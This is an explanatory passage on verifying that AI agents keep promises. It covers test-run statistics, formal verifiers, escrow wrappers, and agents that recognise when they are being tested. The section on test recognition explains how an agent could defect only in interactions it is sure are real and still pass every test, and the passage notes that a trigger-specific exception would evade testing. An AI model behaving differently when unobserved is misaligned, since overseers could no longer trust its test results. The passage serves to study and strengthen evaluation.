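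### How many runs are enough

If an agent fails with probability *f* in each run, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When this chance is below 5%, an observer who has seen *n* runs without a failure can rule out a failure rate of *f* or more with 95% confidence. For the earlier record of 300 kept agreements, this gives a bound of about 1%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
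|---|---|
| 16.7% | 17 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

The first row matches the trust game, in which Alice needed a robot that cooperated at least 83.3% of the time. If she allows one failure, she needs 27 runs instead of 17. She has to choose the number of runs in advance, because a tester who keeps adding runs until the agent passes will eventually approve agents that should fail.

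The same method works for a mediator. In Chicken, players can safely follow the mediator's advice only if the probability that it tells both to yield is at most 1/2. Suppose they examine 54 past draws and find that it told both to yield in 18 of them, or 1/3. If the true probability were 1/2, a count this low would occur only about 1% of the time. At the looser standard of 5%, 10 such draws out of 30 would be enough.

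If a language model's action is a single token and the observer can see the model's scores, one run is enough to give the probability of each action on that input. When the model reasons at length before it answers, its answer depends on which reasoning it happens to produce, so the observer has to estimate the probabilities from repeated runs.

As with the record of 300 agreements, all these figures assume that the test inputs resemble the real ones. Running a deterministic agent 300 times on the same message gives no more evidence than running it once.

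### When the agent can recognise a test

Even realistic tests can mislead if the agent notices that they are tests. Since 2025, researchers have found that leading language models can distinguish records of tests from records of real use far better than chance. Some models remark in their written reasoning that a situation looks staged. In some experiments, models behaved worse after researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this suspicion. These findings undermine the assumption that an agent's behaviour in tests is a fair sample, though they don't show that a given agent will break its promises when it believes nobody is testing it.

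How much damage this does depends on the kind of mistake the agent makes. Suppose it defects whenever it thinks an interaction is real, and it mistakes one test in ten for a real interaction. Its chance of getting through 300 tests without defecting is 0.9³⁰⁰, which is practically zero. To have even a 5% chance, it must mistake fewer than one test in a hundred. A cautious agent could pass by defecting only when it is certain an interaction is real. If a fifth of real deals include something no tester can fake, such as a confirmed bank transfer, it could defect in those deals and still pass every test.

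The best tests therefore reuse real inputs, including the prompt, the tools and the conversation history. An observer could also mix the real interaction into a series of simulated ones, so that the agent can't tell which one is real. If the real interaction involves an outside event that the observer can't reproduce, more runs don't help.

Failures that are merely rare are easier to estimate than failures that depend on the agent spotting a test. Suppose an agent breaks its promise in 1% of the conversations that mention a competitor, and one conversation in 10,000 mentions one, so the overall failure rate is one in a million. An observer who suspects the cause can write tests in which half of the conversations mention a competitor, and the agent will fail about one test in 200. Such conversations are 5,000 times as common in the tests as in real use, so she can divide 1/200 by 5,000 to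 get the overall rate, using a few thousand runs instead of several million.

Another method, for models that reveal their scores, is to record the probability the model gives to the bad action on each test input. If the highest probabilities rise steadily as the observer tests more inputs, she can extrapolate to more inputs than she can test. Researchers have used both approaches on language models with some success. Neither would find an exception triggered by one particular 20-digit number, because the model shows no sign of the exception on inputs close to the trigger.

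### Proofs about the network itself

A proof would cover the inputs that nobody tests. Researchers have developed programs, called verifiers, that prove statements about neural networks for every input in a range. Suppose Bill's agent is a tiny network that receives a number *x* between 0 and 1 and cooperates if its output is positive:

*a* = max(0, 2*x* − 1)

*b* = max(0, 1 − 2*x*)

output = 1.5 − *a* − *b*

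A verifier can first work out that *a* and *b* both lie between 0 and 1, so the output is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This doesn't prove cooperation, because the calculation allows for *a* and *b* both being 1, which never happens. The verifier therefore splits the range of *x* in two. When *x* is at most 1/2, *a* is 0, and when *x* is at least 1/2, *b* is 0. The output is at least 0.5 in both cases, so the agent cooperates on every input, including those nobody has tested.

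This is difficult because each unit of this kind can be on or off, so 50 undecided units can require checking up to 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵. Verifiers avoid most of these by computing tighter ranges and splitting only where necessary. The verifier α,β-CROWN won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025. A standard benchmark uses networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 such units and five inputs. Verifiers can also handle some image classifiers with millions of weights, but for these they typically prove only that small changes to one particular image won't change its label.

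A language-model agent is harder to verify because it is thousands of times larger and because it is unclear what to prove. A verifier needs formulas that specify the set of inputs and the forbidden outputs, but "cooperates on every message from Rose" covers an astronomical number of messages, many with no obvious meaning.

Understanding how a network works can shorten a proof about it. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers (the type of network behind language models) that had learned to pick the largest of a few numbers. Trying every input proves a network's accuracy exactly but takes the most computation. Proofs that used an explanation of the network's internals were much shorter, but most guaranteed a lower accuracy than the network actually had. The gap came largely from small, patternless errors in the weights. The explanation left these out, so the proof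 had to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up. The proofs are also about average accuracy, so they allow some exceptions, as the partial proof about the Goldbach program did.

### A small checked program around the model

An owner can avoid proving anything about the network by limiting what it controls. Suppose Bill puts his cap in escrow and the following program decides what happens to it, where *m* is whatever his model outputs:

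*If Rose's cap has arrived, give her Bill's cap. Otherwise, keep Bill's cap. Use m only for the messages sent to Rose.*

This program satisfies Bill's conditional promise for every possible *m*, so the proof is the same whether the model has a thousand weights or a trillion. Rice's theorem does not prevent us from checking a single short wrapper like this one or the checker in the travel example.

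Wrappers are better at preventing actions than at ensuring them. To guarantee that an agent never spends more than 2,000, a wrapper only has to control the agent's access to the money. To guarantee that Bill hands over his cap, the wrapper must hold the cap itself, since otherwise the model or Bill could do nothing. It must also control every route to the action. A spending limit on one bank account doesn't cap the agent's total spending if the agent can use another account. The wrapper needs binding like any other program, although a page of code is much easier to publish and attest than a large model with all its tools.

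Formal verification suits promises about the software around a model. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) considers "zero data retention", a promise by AI companies not to keep what customers send. Users have no evidence that the software enforces this promise. In November 2026, after reports of privacy failures, OpenRouter removed 125 services from its list of those eligible for the label. Whether a server deletes a message doesn't depend on how the model processes it, so a proof about the server's software could verify the promise without any analysis of the model's weights.

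### How far formal guarantees can reach

Optimists about formal guarantees argue that AI is removing the main obstacle, which has always been the labour of writing proofs, as it did for Duclaux and colleagues' theorems and the Riemann hypothesis. They add that an AI could write an ordinary program to do the part of the job that matters, and prove that the program keeps the promise. The network would then only advise, so nobody would have to prove anything about today's networks as they are.

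Sceptics reply that proofs have a deeper problem than the labour they require, because a proof is about symbols and most of what people want from each other is hard to put into symbols. "Pays 100 if the goods arrive" is a formula only once "arrive" has been defined, and even then no proof can stop a dishonest warehouse from reporting a delivery that never happened. "Gives honest advice" has no accepted formula. Proofs also tend not to cover the machine that acts. FlashProve's designers proved the security of their protocol in Lean but, as Solberg notes, only tested the programs that carry it out. Song likewise lists the link between the proved design and the working code as unverified.

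Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different promises. A promise to transfer money, release a file or stay under a limit concerns actions that a program can recognise and control. The optimists have the better case for these promises, and a wrapper can already provide the proof grade. A wrapper can't enforce a promise to negotiate fairly or to keep someone's interests in mind, because that depends on what the model says and why. An observer today has to predict whether the agent will keep such a promise from how it behaves in tests, which it may recognise as tests.
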